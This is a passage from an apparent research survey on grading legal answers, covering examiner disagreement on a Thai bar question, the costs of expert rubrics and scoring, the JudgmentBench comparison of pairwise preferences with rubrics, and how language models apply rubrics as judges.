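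In the second question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. In part (a), two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them, and the seller wanted the company to pay. According to the reference answer, a company can generally rely on a registered change of directors under Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code. Section 1023/1 makes an exception for a seller who acted in good faith, so the company had to pay. Three candidates reached this result but cited only Section 1023, not the exception.

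| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of the other twelve | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The examiners agreed that the result was right. In the first disputed answer, B and C thought the reasoning was good because the candidate had discussed the seller's good faith, even without naming the section. A considered the omission decisive. A has a point, since the general rule on its own would let the company refuse to pay.

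Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat both views as consistent readings of the regulation. But the regulation requires examiners to score each issue in a question separately, and the missing exception concerns only part (a), which was worth 5 of the 10 points. Part (b) was about a purchase by the new directors, and the first disputed answer reached the right conclusion there too. A gave that answer a total of 1, so A gave almost nothing for part (b) either, which the missing exception doesn't explain. With a separate score for each part, the researchers could have seen where the examiners differed.

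The researchers also gave 26 models the same material as the examiners: the question, the regulation, the reference answer and the candidate's answer. In the results, published in June 2026, 22 of the models agreed with the majority, giving the three disputed answers an average of at least 5 points. They included GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several small open-weight models. Sixteen of the 22 averaged between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's scores. Three other models averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, averaging 2.3, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5 points, so no model consistently graded as A did.

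An average can also be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell in the middle because it gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. A model's own exam score also did not predict which graders it agreed with. Claude 4.6 Opus had earned 20 of 30 points on the exam and Grok 4.1 Fast only 8, but both graded the disputed answers much as B and C did.

Three models the researchers studied more closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, reached an alpha of 0.77 with one another, about twice the examiners' figure. The models' alpha fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the reference answer, so much of their agreement came from working with the same texts.

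Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that researchers who choose the model judge closest to the average examiner will adopt the majority's reading and lose the minority's. The warning is correct, and a reading isn't right just because more models share it, since the 26 models are hardly independent. Failing to grade like examiner A is less clearly a defect, because A's total is hard to reconcile with the regulation. The evidence is also thin, because three answers to one question amount to little more than a single disagreement, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

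Someone with authority over the exam could settle how many points an answer loses for a missing section number in a line or two of a task-specific rubric, for example by giving 4 points for applying the good-faith exception in substance and 1 point for naming Section 1023/1. The examiners might still disagree about whether an answer applies the exception, but they could no longer differ by 7 points over a missing number.

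### Where disagreement comes from

When two experts give different scores, the remedy depends on why they disagree. Experts using the rubric for Ms Weber's vacuum cleaner could disagree in at least four ways.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | The criterion reads "discusses the invoice". One expert accepts a mention, while the other expects an argument. |
| Different severity | Both experts expect an argument, but only one accepts a single thin sentence. |
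| Overall impression | The answer is so well written that an expert credits it with a definition it does not contain. |
| Legal dispute | The experts disagree about whether "mainly" refers to how often Weber uses the machine in her flat or for how long. |

The best way to fix an ambiguous rubric is to reword it. Training can also help by telling graders which reading to use, but someone who reuses the rubric a year later will not have attended the training. Adding graders does not solve the problem. For example, the three examiners' grades for the first disputed Thai answer average 5.3, a score none of them thought it deserved.

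Differences in severity are easier to recognise, because a strict grader tends to be strict with every answer. On the twelve undisputed Thai answers, A's average was about 0.7 points below that of B and C. On the three disputed answers it was 5.6 points below, so severity explains only a small part of that gap. Practising on the same answers can bring strict and lenient graders closer together, and researchers can adjust scores to correct a consistent difference. Adding graders also helps, provided they are not all strict. Rewording the criteria helps less, because even a clear criterion leaves some room for severity. Nagl reports that graders differ in severity even when they share a rubric.

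The influence of a grader's overall impression is harder to detect because it can make the scores within an answer look consistent. Graders can reduce it by scoring one criterion in all the answers before moving to the next, and by pointing to the passage that earns each point. Training can teach these habits, but clearer rubric wording alone will not keep an overall impression from affecting the scores.

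Adding graders helps only if their preferences differ, because averaging preserves any preference they all share. In the American study, the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96 but still correlated at 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Students with neat handwriting may also have been better at law, but Nagl cites separate research in which legible handwriting raised grades.

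A real disagreement about the law needs a different response. Training could make the experts agree on how to read "mainly", but they would all reject the same defensible answer. Adding graders would usefully show which view is more popular, but it wouldn't make the other view wrong. Rewording the criterion helps only if the new version credits both views. Researchers can recognise such disagreements by asking the experts for their reasons. In the Thai case, the examiners agreed about who had to pay but not about how much credit the reasoning deserved, so their disagreement was about grading rather than the law.

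Graders sometimes disagree only because one of them was tired and overlooked a sentence. Additional graders help most with this kind of error, because they are unlikely to overlook the same sentence.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Experts' scores can agree almost perfectly even when the rubric does not measure legal reasoning. For instance, any two lawyers who follow LEGIT's guide should give full marks for an issue to an answer that states the court's conclusion but gives no reasons.

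In the American study, Klein and Hart also had two people without legal training grade the answers, and their average grades correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. A combination of the students' law school admission test scores and the length of their answers correlated with it at 0.68. By a rough calculation from the reliability of 0.58, a single professor's grades would correlate with the average of the other professors at about 0.75. Test scores and answer length, which can be obtained without reading the answers, therefore predicted the professors' average only somewhat less well than a single professor's grades would.

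This does not prove that the professors rewarded length, since good students may write more because they see more issues. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, examined the content of the essays and found that high grades went with focusing on major issues and arguing both sides. This evidence that the grades reflected legal skill came from examining the essays, not from calculating how far the professors agreed.

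The deletion test that Nagl proposes for automatic graders would also work for human experts. They would score a good answer with and without its decisive argument, not knowing which version is which. If they give both versions the same score, the rubric is not measuring that argument, however closely the experts agree with each other.

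## What expert rubrics and expert scoring cost

Researchers pay experts once to write a rubric, but they pay for scoring again with each answer, additional grader and new model. Scoring can therefore cost more than writing the rubric, even when the rubric seems expensive.

### Writing a rubric

For *LexRubric*, each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question, depending on difficulty, for a reference answer and a set of criteria. Three experts worked on every question, so one question cost between $132 and $221. The fees for all 872 questions came to about $154,000, or $177 per question. Only 649 questions entered the benchmark, which raises the cost to about $237 per usable question, or $12.50 for each of the 12,337 criteria.

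The real cost was probably somewhat higher. Up to 40 of the 649 questions came from another benchmark with their rubrics already written, and excluding them raises the fees to about $253 per question. The $154,000 also equals the cost of 872 questions at three times the middle of the fee range, so it seems to include nothing for agreeing on common standards, merging the three drafts or approving the later repairs.

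Shi and colleagues report that each question in PLawBench took an average of three hours of work. The 850 questions therefore took 2,550 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one lawyer. This total includes the facts of the case, the reference answer and the checks by other experts, so the rubrics alone took less time.

The researchers put the labour cost at more than 100 yuan (about $14) per question. The true cost was probably well above that, because a figure close to 100 yuan would mean that practising lawyers and doctoral students earned less than $5 an hour. It would also be about a tenth of what *LexRubric* paid per question in the same country. Multiplying the hours worked by local pay would give a better estimate for a similar dataset.

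Pay varies a great deal, as the rates from three other legal benchmarks show: *LexPilot* (2026), *DLawBench* (2026) and *KoBLEX* (2025).

| Benchmark | Who did the work | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot*, China | undergraduates | 7 |
| *LexPilot*, China | experts with a master's degree in law | 15 |
| *DLawBench* | annotators with legal training | 25–40 |
| *KoBLEX*, Korea | legal experts | 30 |
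| *DLawBench* | legal experts who checked the model judges | 40–60 |
| LEGIT (Lee and colleagues), Korea | licensed lawyers | 187 |

PLawBench's 2,550 hours would cost about $38,000 at the rate for the *LexPilot* experts and $477,000 at the LEGIT lawyers' rate of $187 an hour. Differences between countries explain only part of this gap, because the two Korean rates differ by a factor of six. Even $187 would be low in American commercial law, where *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued an hour contributed through partner firms at $1,000.

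### Scoring an answer

The seven lawyers who tested LEGIT worked a total of 12.78 hours, which cost about $2,390. Two groups each judged 300 issues in 44 answers. If each group judged every issue once, they gave 600 verdicts at about $4 and 77 seconds each, or $27 and nearly nine minutes for one group to judge one answer. If all seven lawyers judged all 300 issues, which the description does not rule out, each verdict cost $1.14 and took 22 seconds.

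Scoring cost far less in *LexRubric* than in LEGIT. Three experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions for about $221 in total, or about $1.50 per expert for each question. A question has 19 criteria on average, so if the fee covered all six answers, each verdict on a criterion cost about 1.3 cents, roughly 1/300 of the cost in LEGIT.

Differences in pay and grading time explain part of the gap. Going by the table, a Chinese legal expert may earn a twelfth of what the Korean lawyers earned. A grader who scores six answers to the same question in a row has to read the question and the rubric only once. A self-contained yes-or-no criterion is also quicker to check than a court's exact conclusion.

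But these reasons are not enough. At $15 an hour, $1.50 buys six minutes, and an expert would have to read six answers and decide 114 criteria in that time, which at about three seconds per criterion is too fast to do carefully. Perhaps the experts worked for much less than $15 an hour, or perhaps the fee covered only one answer per question, which would leave a more believable 19 seconds per criterion. $4 is the safer figure for a budget. The time the experts spent also matters for the benchmark's results, because the researchers tested their model judge against these experts' verdicts.

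Writing and scoring can be compared by time rather than pay, using the LEGIT lawyers' speed of 77 seconds per verdict. At that speed, grading one answer to an average PLawBench question, which has about 15 criteria, would take about 19 minutes. Grading ten answers would take longer than the three hours it took to produce the whole question. Shi and colleagues tested 24 models, producing 20,400 answers. One grader would have needed about 6,400 hours to score them all, compared with 2,550 hours for writing the benchmark. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro score them instead.

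### Scoring a whole dataset

LEGIT has 24,406 cases with a median of seven issues each. Having one lawyer score one answer to each case would take about 171,000 verdicts and cost roughly $680,000 at $4 per verdict.

| Task | Verdicts | Lawyer hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per case, one lawyer | 171,000 | 3,600 | $680,000 |
| The same with two lawyers per answer | 342,000 | 7,300 | $1.4 million |
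| Answers from ten models, one lawyer | 1.7 million | 36,000 | $6.8 million |
| A training run of 60 steps | 108,000 | 2,300 | $430,000 |
| One pass through all training cases, eight answers each | 1.35 million | 29,000 | $5.4 million |

These estimates assume that every case has seven issues and that lawyers work at the same pay and speed as in the small test. The average number of issues is probably higher than the median, since a few cases have very many. The estimates also leave out recruiting, running practice rounds and resolving disagreements. But a lawyer with thousands of hours of work ahead might accept a lower rate.

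The last two rows cover reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same case and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with batches of 32 cases and eight answers per case. Their listed settings include a stop at 60 steps, which would mean 32 × 8 × 60 = 15,360 answers. A longer run would cost proportionally more.

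If people did the grading, the delay would be an even bigger obstacle than the money. The next training step cannot start until the current 256 answers are scored, which would take one lawyer about 38 hours. The whole run took 41.6 hours with another model as judge. Matching that pace would have required about 55 lawyers scoring answers around the clock.

### Costs that the fees do not show

Not every lawyer can write a good rubric for a given question. Akyürek and colleagues needed 182 professionals for 1,100 tasks, or about six tasks per person. Candidates had to pass a résumé check and a qualification test, and each contributed only in their own field. Shi and colleagues recruited 39 experts but chose only 17 to lead the validation, because their work best matched the researchers' requirements. A fee per question does not reflect the time spent finding and testing such people. In a small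 field of law, more money may not produce more rubrics quickly, because few people can write them.

Rubrics also transfer poorly between jurisdictions. *LexRubric* and PLawBench cover only Chinese law, which Shi and colleagues describe as a trade-off for realistic tasks. In another country, Ms Weber might have a different number of days to cancel, or the period might start on a different date. Akyürek and colleagues' tasks involve 47 US states and territories. At *LexRubric*'s $237 per rubric, writing one for the same question in all 47 would cost about $11,000 in total. An expert could probably reuse the facts and many of the criteria, but someone who knows the local law would still have to check them.

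Rubrics also need updating when the law changes. If the legislature extended Weber's 14 days to 30, the old rubric would mark a correct answer wrong and give credit for an outdated one. Shi and colleagues found that the GPT models they tested sometimes cited repealed statutes, which an outdated rubric would credit. Researchers can make the affected criteria easier to find by dating each rubric and recording which provision each criterion depends on. They can also tell the model to answer under the law as it stood on a certain day. The rubric then stays valid without further work, but after a few years the benchmark tests outdated law that clients no longer need.

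*LexRubric* spent about $39,000, a quarter of its fees, on questions that it later dropped. Some of those questions were probably sound and were dropped only because they didn't separate the three test models.

Keeping some tasks private adds to the cost. If published questions and rubrics end up in a model's training data, the model may score well without being any better at law. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 tasks but kept a separate private set. If a new model does much better on the public tasks than on comparable private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data. But private tasks cost as much to write as public ones, and outside researchers cannot check them for mistakes. Researchers must also write a replacement each time they publish a private task.

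### Ways to save expert time

Scoring only a sample is the simplest way to save money, and it often works well for comparing whole models, but the results are less precise. On all 649 *LexRubric* questions, the difference between the two best models had a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 percentage points in either direction. With 50 questions, the interval would be √(649/50) = 3.6 times as wide, or about 4 points either way. The four best models are within 2 points of one another, so a sample of 50 could not reliably rank them. A sample can also miss small fields entirely. Only 11 of the 649 questions concern consumer rights, product quality or healthcare, and a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than one of them on average. Sampling doesn't help much with training, because every answer the model learns from needs a score.

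Another option is to have one expert write each rubric and others check some of them. With one expert instead of three, *LexRubric*'s fees would have fallen from $154,000 to about $51,000. The danger is that the expert leaves something out, like the forgotten invoice in Weber's case. Shi and colleagues had law professors audit a random 20% of their questions, in addition to the regular checks. If 17 of the 850 rubrics had contained a serious mistake, the professors would have seen three or four of them and missed the other 13 or so. An audit like this measures how common mistakes are, but the team can fix the rest only if they follow a pattern it can search for.

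Cheaper workers can also write a first draft. For *LexPilot*, 16 undergraduates drafted 800 requests for legal advice in 80 hours, for $560. Two experts then each reviewed all 800 in 15 hours, or just over a minute per request. They could work that fast because they only had to decide whether a request contained enough facts. Someone reviewing a rubric has to solve the case to notice a missing criterion, so having cheaper workers draft rubrics would save much less.

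*LegalRewardBench* (2026) saves expert time on scoring. Annotators with legal training write the rubrics, and a model scores the candidate answers to questions without a checkable answer. The researchers then pair answers whose scores clearly differ, and one annotator checks whether the higher-scoring answer is better. If the annotator disagrees, the researchers discard the pair. This produces reliable examples with little expert work, but it excludes close calls and disputed cases. A model judge that does well on the remaining pairs may still fail on the cases where a second lawyer would be most useful.

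Cutting criteria from a rubric reduces scoring time by less than the share of criteria cut, because the grader still has to read the whole answer. Of the five criteria in Weber's rubric, an expert might drop the two worth 1 point each, on the deadline and the conclusion. That would remove 40% of the verdicts and only 20% of the points, but save well under 40% of the grader's time. An answer that gets the deadline wrong would also no longer lose a point.

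### The price of a model judge

*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), a study of company question-answering systems, estimates that GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, could judge one answer for about 1.4 cents, assuming about 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. If judging one LEGIT issue took the same amount of text, 171,000 verdicts would cost about $2,400, compared with $680,000 for lawyers. Long legal answers could make the model several times more expensive, but it would still cost far less than lawyers.

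The cost of scoring also depends on whether the judge considers each criterion separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this on nine datasets from outside law. Judging each criterion separately cost 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once with the model Luna, and 1.6 times as much with DeepSeek. The cost rises far less than the number of requests, partly because providers charge less for text that a model has just processed. Without that discount, it would have been 2.4 times as much with Luna and 1.8 times as much with DeepSeek. Researchers can also choose a cheaper judge. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini after finding that it agreed with experts about as well as GPT-4.1.

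At these prices, most of the remaining cost is paying the experts who write the rubrics and test the model judge. The lawyers' 600 verdicts on LEGIT cost about as much as a model's verdicts on the entire dataset would.

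## Comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them

In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, without scoring either. A grader who can't decide whether an answer deserves 6 points or 7 may still see at once that it is better than another. Nagl calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, though only for ranking answers.

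### From single choices to a ranking

Suppose 15 lawyers compare three answers to Ms Weber's case. Answer A weighs her use of the vacuum cleaner in the flat against the name on the invoice. Answer B defines a consumer but ignores the invoice. Answer C claims that anyone may return goods within 14 days.

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 5 |
| B against C | 10 to 5 |
| A against C | 12 to 3 |

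Researchers usually turn such votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a strength s and assumes that a grader prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely, which here are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. With these strengths, A should win 4/6 of the votes against B, or 10 out of 15, and 4/5 of the votes against C, or 12 out of 15. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would have been enough to predict that A would win 12 to 3. Researchers can therefore rank many answers without comparing every pair.

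Only the ratios between the strengths matter. Strengths of 400, 200 and 100 would fit the votes equally well, so a reader cannot tell from the strengths whether A is an excellent answer or just the least bad of the three.

The model also assumes that one number per answer is enough, which is not always true. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, ranks legal AI systems by Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same model on another scale. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) describes one of Harvey's tests, in which lawyers preferred system D to system A in 54% of comparisons. Yet A beat the weakest system, B, in 79% of comparisons, while D beat B in only 74%. No set of ratings can reproduce both results, because a system rated above A should also do better than A against B.

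### The JudgmentBench experiment

Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers rank answers better by comparing them or by scoring them with a rubric. Their benchmark, JudgmentBench, has 30 tasks from commercial law practice, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour or charting the harms a witness alleged in a deposition. Harvey supplied the tasks and its experts' rubrics, which have 2 to 26 criteria each.

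Nobody knows the true order of a set of legal memos, so the researchers tried to create a set with a known order. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). For each answer, the prompt set six qualities to the same level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, nuance, and judgment (willingness to take a position). The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level. A partner at a large law firm found the differences between levels plausible. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

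The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert data for AI development, recruited the other 40. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods. On one task, the lawyer used the rubric to score three answers, one from each level. On the next, the lawyer compared three such answers in all three pairs and had to pick a winner each time, even if the two seemed equally good. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

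| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the rubric, the second row compares the scores one lawyer gave to two answers and counts a tie as half a match.

The time saved depends on how many answers there are. Three answers need three comparisons or three scores, and at the speeds in the table, the comparisons take less than half as long. But k answers form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing every pair among six answers would take 29 minutes, while scoring all six would take 28. With ten answers, comparing would take 86 minutes and scoring would take 47. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training, where a group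 of four answers needs up to six comparisons but only four scores. Comparing only some of the pairs reduces the work but makes the ranking less certain.

The lawyers spent about 242 hours, and at the $1,000 hourly billing rate mentioned earlier, their time would be worth $242,000. Collecting the judgments cost much less because Snorkel typically paid its lawyers $100 to $150 an hour, and the others took part through their firms' pro bono programmes without extra pay. Even if everyone had been paid $150 an hour, the total would have been about $36,000.

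### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

The rank correlations make comparison look nearly perfect and the rubric nearly useless, but their accuracy on single comparisons differs by only 13 percentage points. The main reason is that the researchers pooled the judgments on each task before calculating the rank correlation. There were about 17 preferences for each pair of levels. If each is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time, so pooling widens the gap from 13 points to about 29.

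The rank correlation then magnifies it further. With three levels and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

Yang and colleagues explain that even lawyers who were right only 51% of the time would reach a correlation close to 1 if enough of them voted independently. Adding graders does not help a rubric in the same way if its criteria measure the wrong quality.

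The first row of the table is relevant to ranking AI systems with thousands of votes. A law firm that asks one lawyer which of two memos is better is closer to the second row, where the lawyer's choice differs from the intended order a third of the time.

It is also unclear how often lawyers agree when they compare the same two answers, because this happened only three times. By contrast, the agreement of 0.44 on rubric scores, mentioned earlier, rests on 206 overlaps. The nearest substitute is to take two lawyers who judged different answers from the same two levels of a task. They agreed 55.3% of the time on whether the higher level was better. If each lawyer independently preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would agree 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of the time. So apart from a general preference for the higher level, the votes show no sign of a shared view about particular tasks.

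### Why the rubric scores barely differed

Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality levels on each criterion that awards points. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, it earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

The lawyers' scores were spread over the whole range, so this did not happen because every answer got nearly full marks. A more likely explanation is that many criteria give points for a specific piece of content. In one deposition task, for example, answers earn points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. The same model wrote all the answers from the same documents, so it may have found such a phrase at every level or missed it at every level. A lawyer comparing two answers can prefer the one that explains the phrase better, but both get the same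 points if the criterion only requires a mention.

Deductions mattered too, but mostly when a model did the grading. The table shows the average points GPT-5.4 gave.

| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Better answers earned more points but lost them again through deductions. GPT-5.4 multiplied each deduction by the number of times it found the fault, so longer answers had more chances to lose points. Removing deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored excellent answers above intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. The lawyers' share rose only from 57% to 63%.

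Over the 30 tasks and three pairs of levels, GPT-5.4 ordered 64 of 90 pairs correctly by comparing answers, and the same number using the rubric without deductions. This weakens the case against rubrics for GPT-5.4. However, the researchers tried removing the deductions after seeing the results, and the change may not work elsewhere. The result also doesn't show that the deductions were wrong. If the "excellent" answers really contained more errors, the intended order was not quite the true order of quality.

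### Did the lawyers prefer better answers or longer ones?

The excellent answers were about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, while the lawyers matched it in 66.9%. A match with the intended order is therefore weak evidence of legal judgment.

Yang and colleagues also tested models as judges. By November 2026 they had tried eight, and all matched the intended order more often when comparing answers than when scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89% by comparison and 47% with the rubric. This does not make it a better judge than the lawyers, because it may have responded to length, or to what a model from the same family produces when asked for excellent work. When the models compared answers, GPT-5.4-mini's pooled rankings of the three levels had a correlation of 0.61 with the lawyers'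 rankings, and GPT-5.4's had 0.38. But surface features such as word count and the number of headings also predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices better than GPT-5.4's.

To test the effect of length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept the excellent answer from each original pair and had the model write a longer version of the weaker one, so that the difference in length was about the same but reversed. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the new version had about 2,100. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

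The researchers then assumed that reversing the lengths reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else. If L is the effect of length and Q everything else, then

50% + Q + L = 70.3%

50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%). With the lengths balanced, the excellent answer would win 57% of comparisons. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may also have helped the rubric scores.

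The assumption is debatable because a longer memo can cover more of what a client needs, so some of the length effect may reflect quality. Telling the model to write a much longer "intermediate" answer may also have improved it. But the lawyers probably didn't read everything closely. In half of the original comparisons, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, reading the extra words alone would take more than two minutes, longer than the median comparison, although the lawyers saw each answer in two pairs and so may already have read it. The size of the length difference also hardly mattered, which suggests they noticed which answer was longer but not by how much.

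Models show a similar weakness outside law. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer that a model judge had rejected so that it sounded more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. In another test, the judges had to assess only whether two answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers followed them all. The judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons, but gave identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases when they scored the answers separately. The judges were Llama and Qwen models that newer ones have since replaced. The scores may have been steadier partly because they were less sensitive to any difference, good or bad, which also made the rubric look weak in JudgmentBench.

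### How far the result reaches

The rubrics may also have measured something other than what the prompt varied. Yang and colleagues checked 84 criteria from five rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness, so judgment and nuance played a much smaller part in the scores than in the prompt. Nagl adds that nobody had tested these rubrics on graded answers, and that real answers differ in which issues they address, a difference rubrics are good at detecting. For example, Ms Weber's rubric would easily separate an answer that discusses the invoice from one that overlooks it.

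Real answers also tend to be good at some things and bad at others, whereas the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together. In a further test with mixed levels of these qualities, GPT-5.4 still did better when comparing answers (58%) than when scoring them (45%), but no lawyers took part.

Yang and colleagues warn against endorsing comparisons uncritically. They consider rubrics weak as a summary of overall quality but valuable for showing what an answer lacks. They still suggest comparison as the default for legal evaluations, with rubrics for cases that require such a diagnosis. That seems reasonable for choosing between two AI products, but evaluations that study legal reasoning are usually meant to provide that diagnosis.

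Two of the partners, Harvey and Snorkel, have commercial interests in the subject. Harvey uses lawyers' preferences to promote its products. For instance, its *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* reports that lawyers preferred its Australian research tool to GPT-5 72% of the time. Snorkel sells the kind of expert data that the study evaluates, and its May 2026 announcement of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues suggests that the advantage comes from the method itself. Of the nine authors, one worked at Harvey, one at Snorkel and seven at Stanford. However, Harvey's own rubrics did badly in the study, and the researchers released their data and published the length test that weakens their main result.

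### What a preference leaves out

A lawyer comparing the two bad answers to Weber's case, the one with the invented rule and the one that skips the invoice, will probably prefer the second. This vote does not record that the first answer got the law wrong, or that the second never applied the definition of a consumer to the disputed fact. From the vote alone, a developer would not know which step of the model's reasoning to improve, and a student would not know what to study.

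The vote also doesn't show that both answers should fail. An answer's rank depends on the others in the comparison, so the same exam script could rank first in a weak year and near the bottom in a strong one. Nagl objects that a bare preference cannot justify a grade, and German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for theirs. Researchers could add a script that examiners consider just good enough to pass and see which answers beat it. That would give the ranking a fixed point, but they would still have to justify their choice of script, and ideally add several to cover different kinds of borderline answer.

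A vote also doesn't show how much better the winner is. De la Roche notes that a system that always wins narrowly gets the same Elo advantage as one that is vastly better. This matters a great deal in legal advice, where the better memo might be only slightly clearer or might prevent a missed deadline.

### Combining comparisons with rubrics

The simplest way to combine comparison with scoring is to ask for a reason with each vote. In Harvey's evaluation system, three to ten lawyers judge each pair and explain their choice. Staff then sort the explanations under four headings: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. The results show, for example, that systems built for long research reports often lose overall but do well on intelligence. However, the headings are too broad to identify a faulty step in the legal reasoning. A lawyer swayed by length can also sincerely write that the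 longer answer was more thorough.

A model can instead judge both answers on every criterion before stating a preference, as in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026). In Weber's case, the record would show that neither bad answer weighed the invoice. But if most criteria end in a tie, as in JudgmentBench, only a few decide the result, and the grader still needs a rule for when every criterion ties.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyer read the rubric first, so as not to overlook the invoice, and then choose the answer that is better overall. They did not test this. When a model used the professor's rubric to compare law-school exam answers in pairs, it did no better than when it scored them.

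Researchers could also use comparisons to find gaps in a rubric. They would look for pairs of answers of similar length in which several lawyers prefer the one with the lower rubric score, and ask them why. If the lawyers name a legal point that the rubric omits, its author can add a criterion. If they disagree with one another, the rubric may be fine and the legal question may be open. This method requires several lawyers to judge the same pair, which almost never happens in JudgmentBench. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) moves toward this by collecting preferences from several lawyers on tasks from litigation, legal aid, arbitration and other fields. It treats their disagreement as a normal part of legal judgment and proposes a separate ranking of models for each lawyer.

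## Having a model apply an expert's rubric

A language model can apply an expert's rubric to a dataset as large as LEGIT for a few thousand dollars, but the scores are useful only if they are close to a lawyer's. Researchers usually check this by having lawyers score a sample of the same answers. Several studies conclude that the model agrees with lawyers about as well as lawyers agree with one another. Some of these conclusions are sound, but others depend on holding the model to an easier standard than the lawyers.

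### From a criterion to a score

Suppose a model judge is scoring the answer to Ms Weber's case that leaves out the invoice: "A consumer may cancel within 14 days, so Weber may cancel." In *LexRubric*, the judge receives the question, the answer and a single criterion, such as whether the answer weighs the use in the flat against the name on the invoice. The judge first writes a short explanation, here that the answer mentions neither fact, and then the verdict "false". The software sends a separate request for each of the other four criteria. The judge returns "true" for the rule and for the conclusion, and a short program adds their points (2 + 1) to give a score of 3 out of 10.

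Language models sometimes add incorrectly, so Nagl recommends using code to add up the points and convert the total into a grade. This also makes it easy to change the weights. If the experts later decide that the invoice should be worth 5 points instead of 4, the program can recalculate every score from the stored verdicts without running the judge again.

Benchmarks differ in what else the judge receives. *LexRubric*'s judge does not receive the expert's reference answer, because each criterion is supposed to be self-contained. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the judge receives the answer being scored, one issue, the party's argument and the court's conclusion, but not the facts of the case, so it can check whether the answer agrees with the court but not whether it contains invented facts. The judge that Nagl and colleagues use for German exams receives the task, the full reference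 solution and then the answer, always in that order, and is not told who wrote the answer. It scores the answer on ten general criteria worth a total of 100 points, and the total score is converted to the German scale of 0 to 18.

A judge can also score the whole rubric in one reply, which is cheaper. The best evidence for scoring each item in a separate request is the finding by Lee and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that models agree more with one another when they judge issue by issue than when they give a single score from 0 to 10. Part of the higher agreement probably comes from the issue-by-issue scoring formula, because half of the points depend on the final order, which two judges will usually read the same way. The single score also has no described level, among its four, that fits an answer that finds every issue but gets the order wrong, so one judge might give such an answer a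 4 and another an 8.

Even a yes-or-no verdict requires a threshold for how closely the answer must match the criterion. *LexRubric* instructs its judge to mark a criterion as unmet if the answer is too general, or if matching it to the criterion would take several steps of inference. This strict rule explains why the answer about fake cigarettes lost 7 points over the exact wording of one criterion. Criteria that list examples are an exception. If a criterion says the answer should remind an employee to give notice, "for example 30 days in writing", an answer that mentions notice passes even if it leaves out the number of days.

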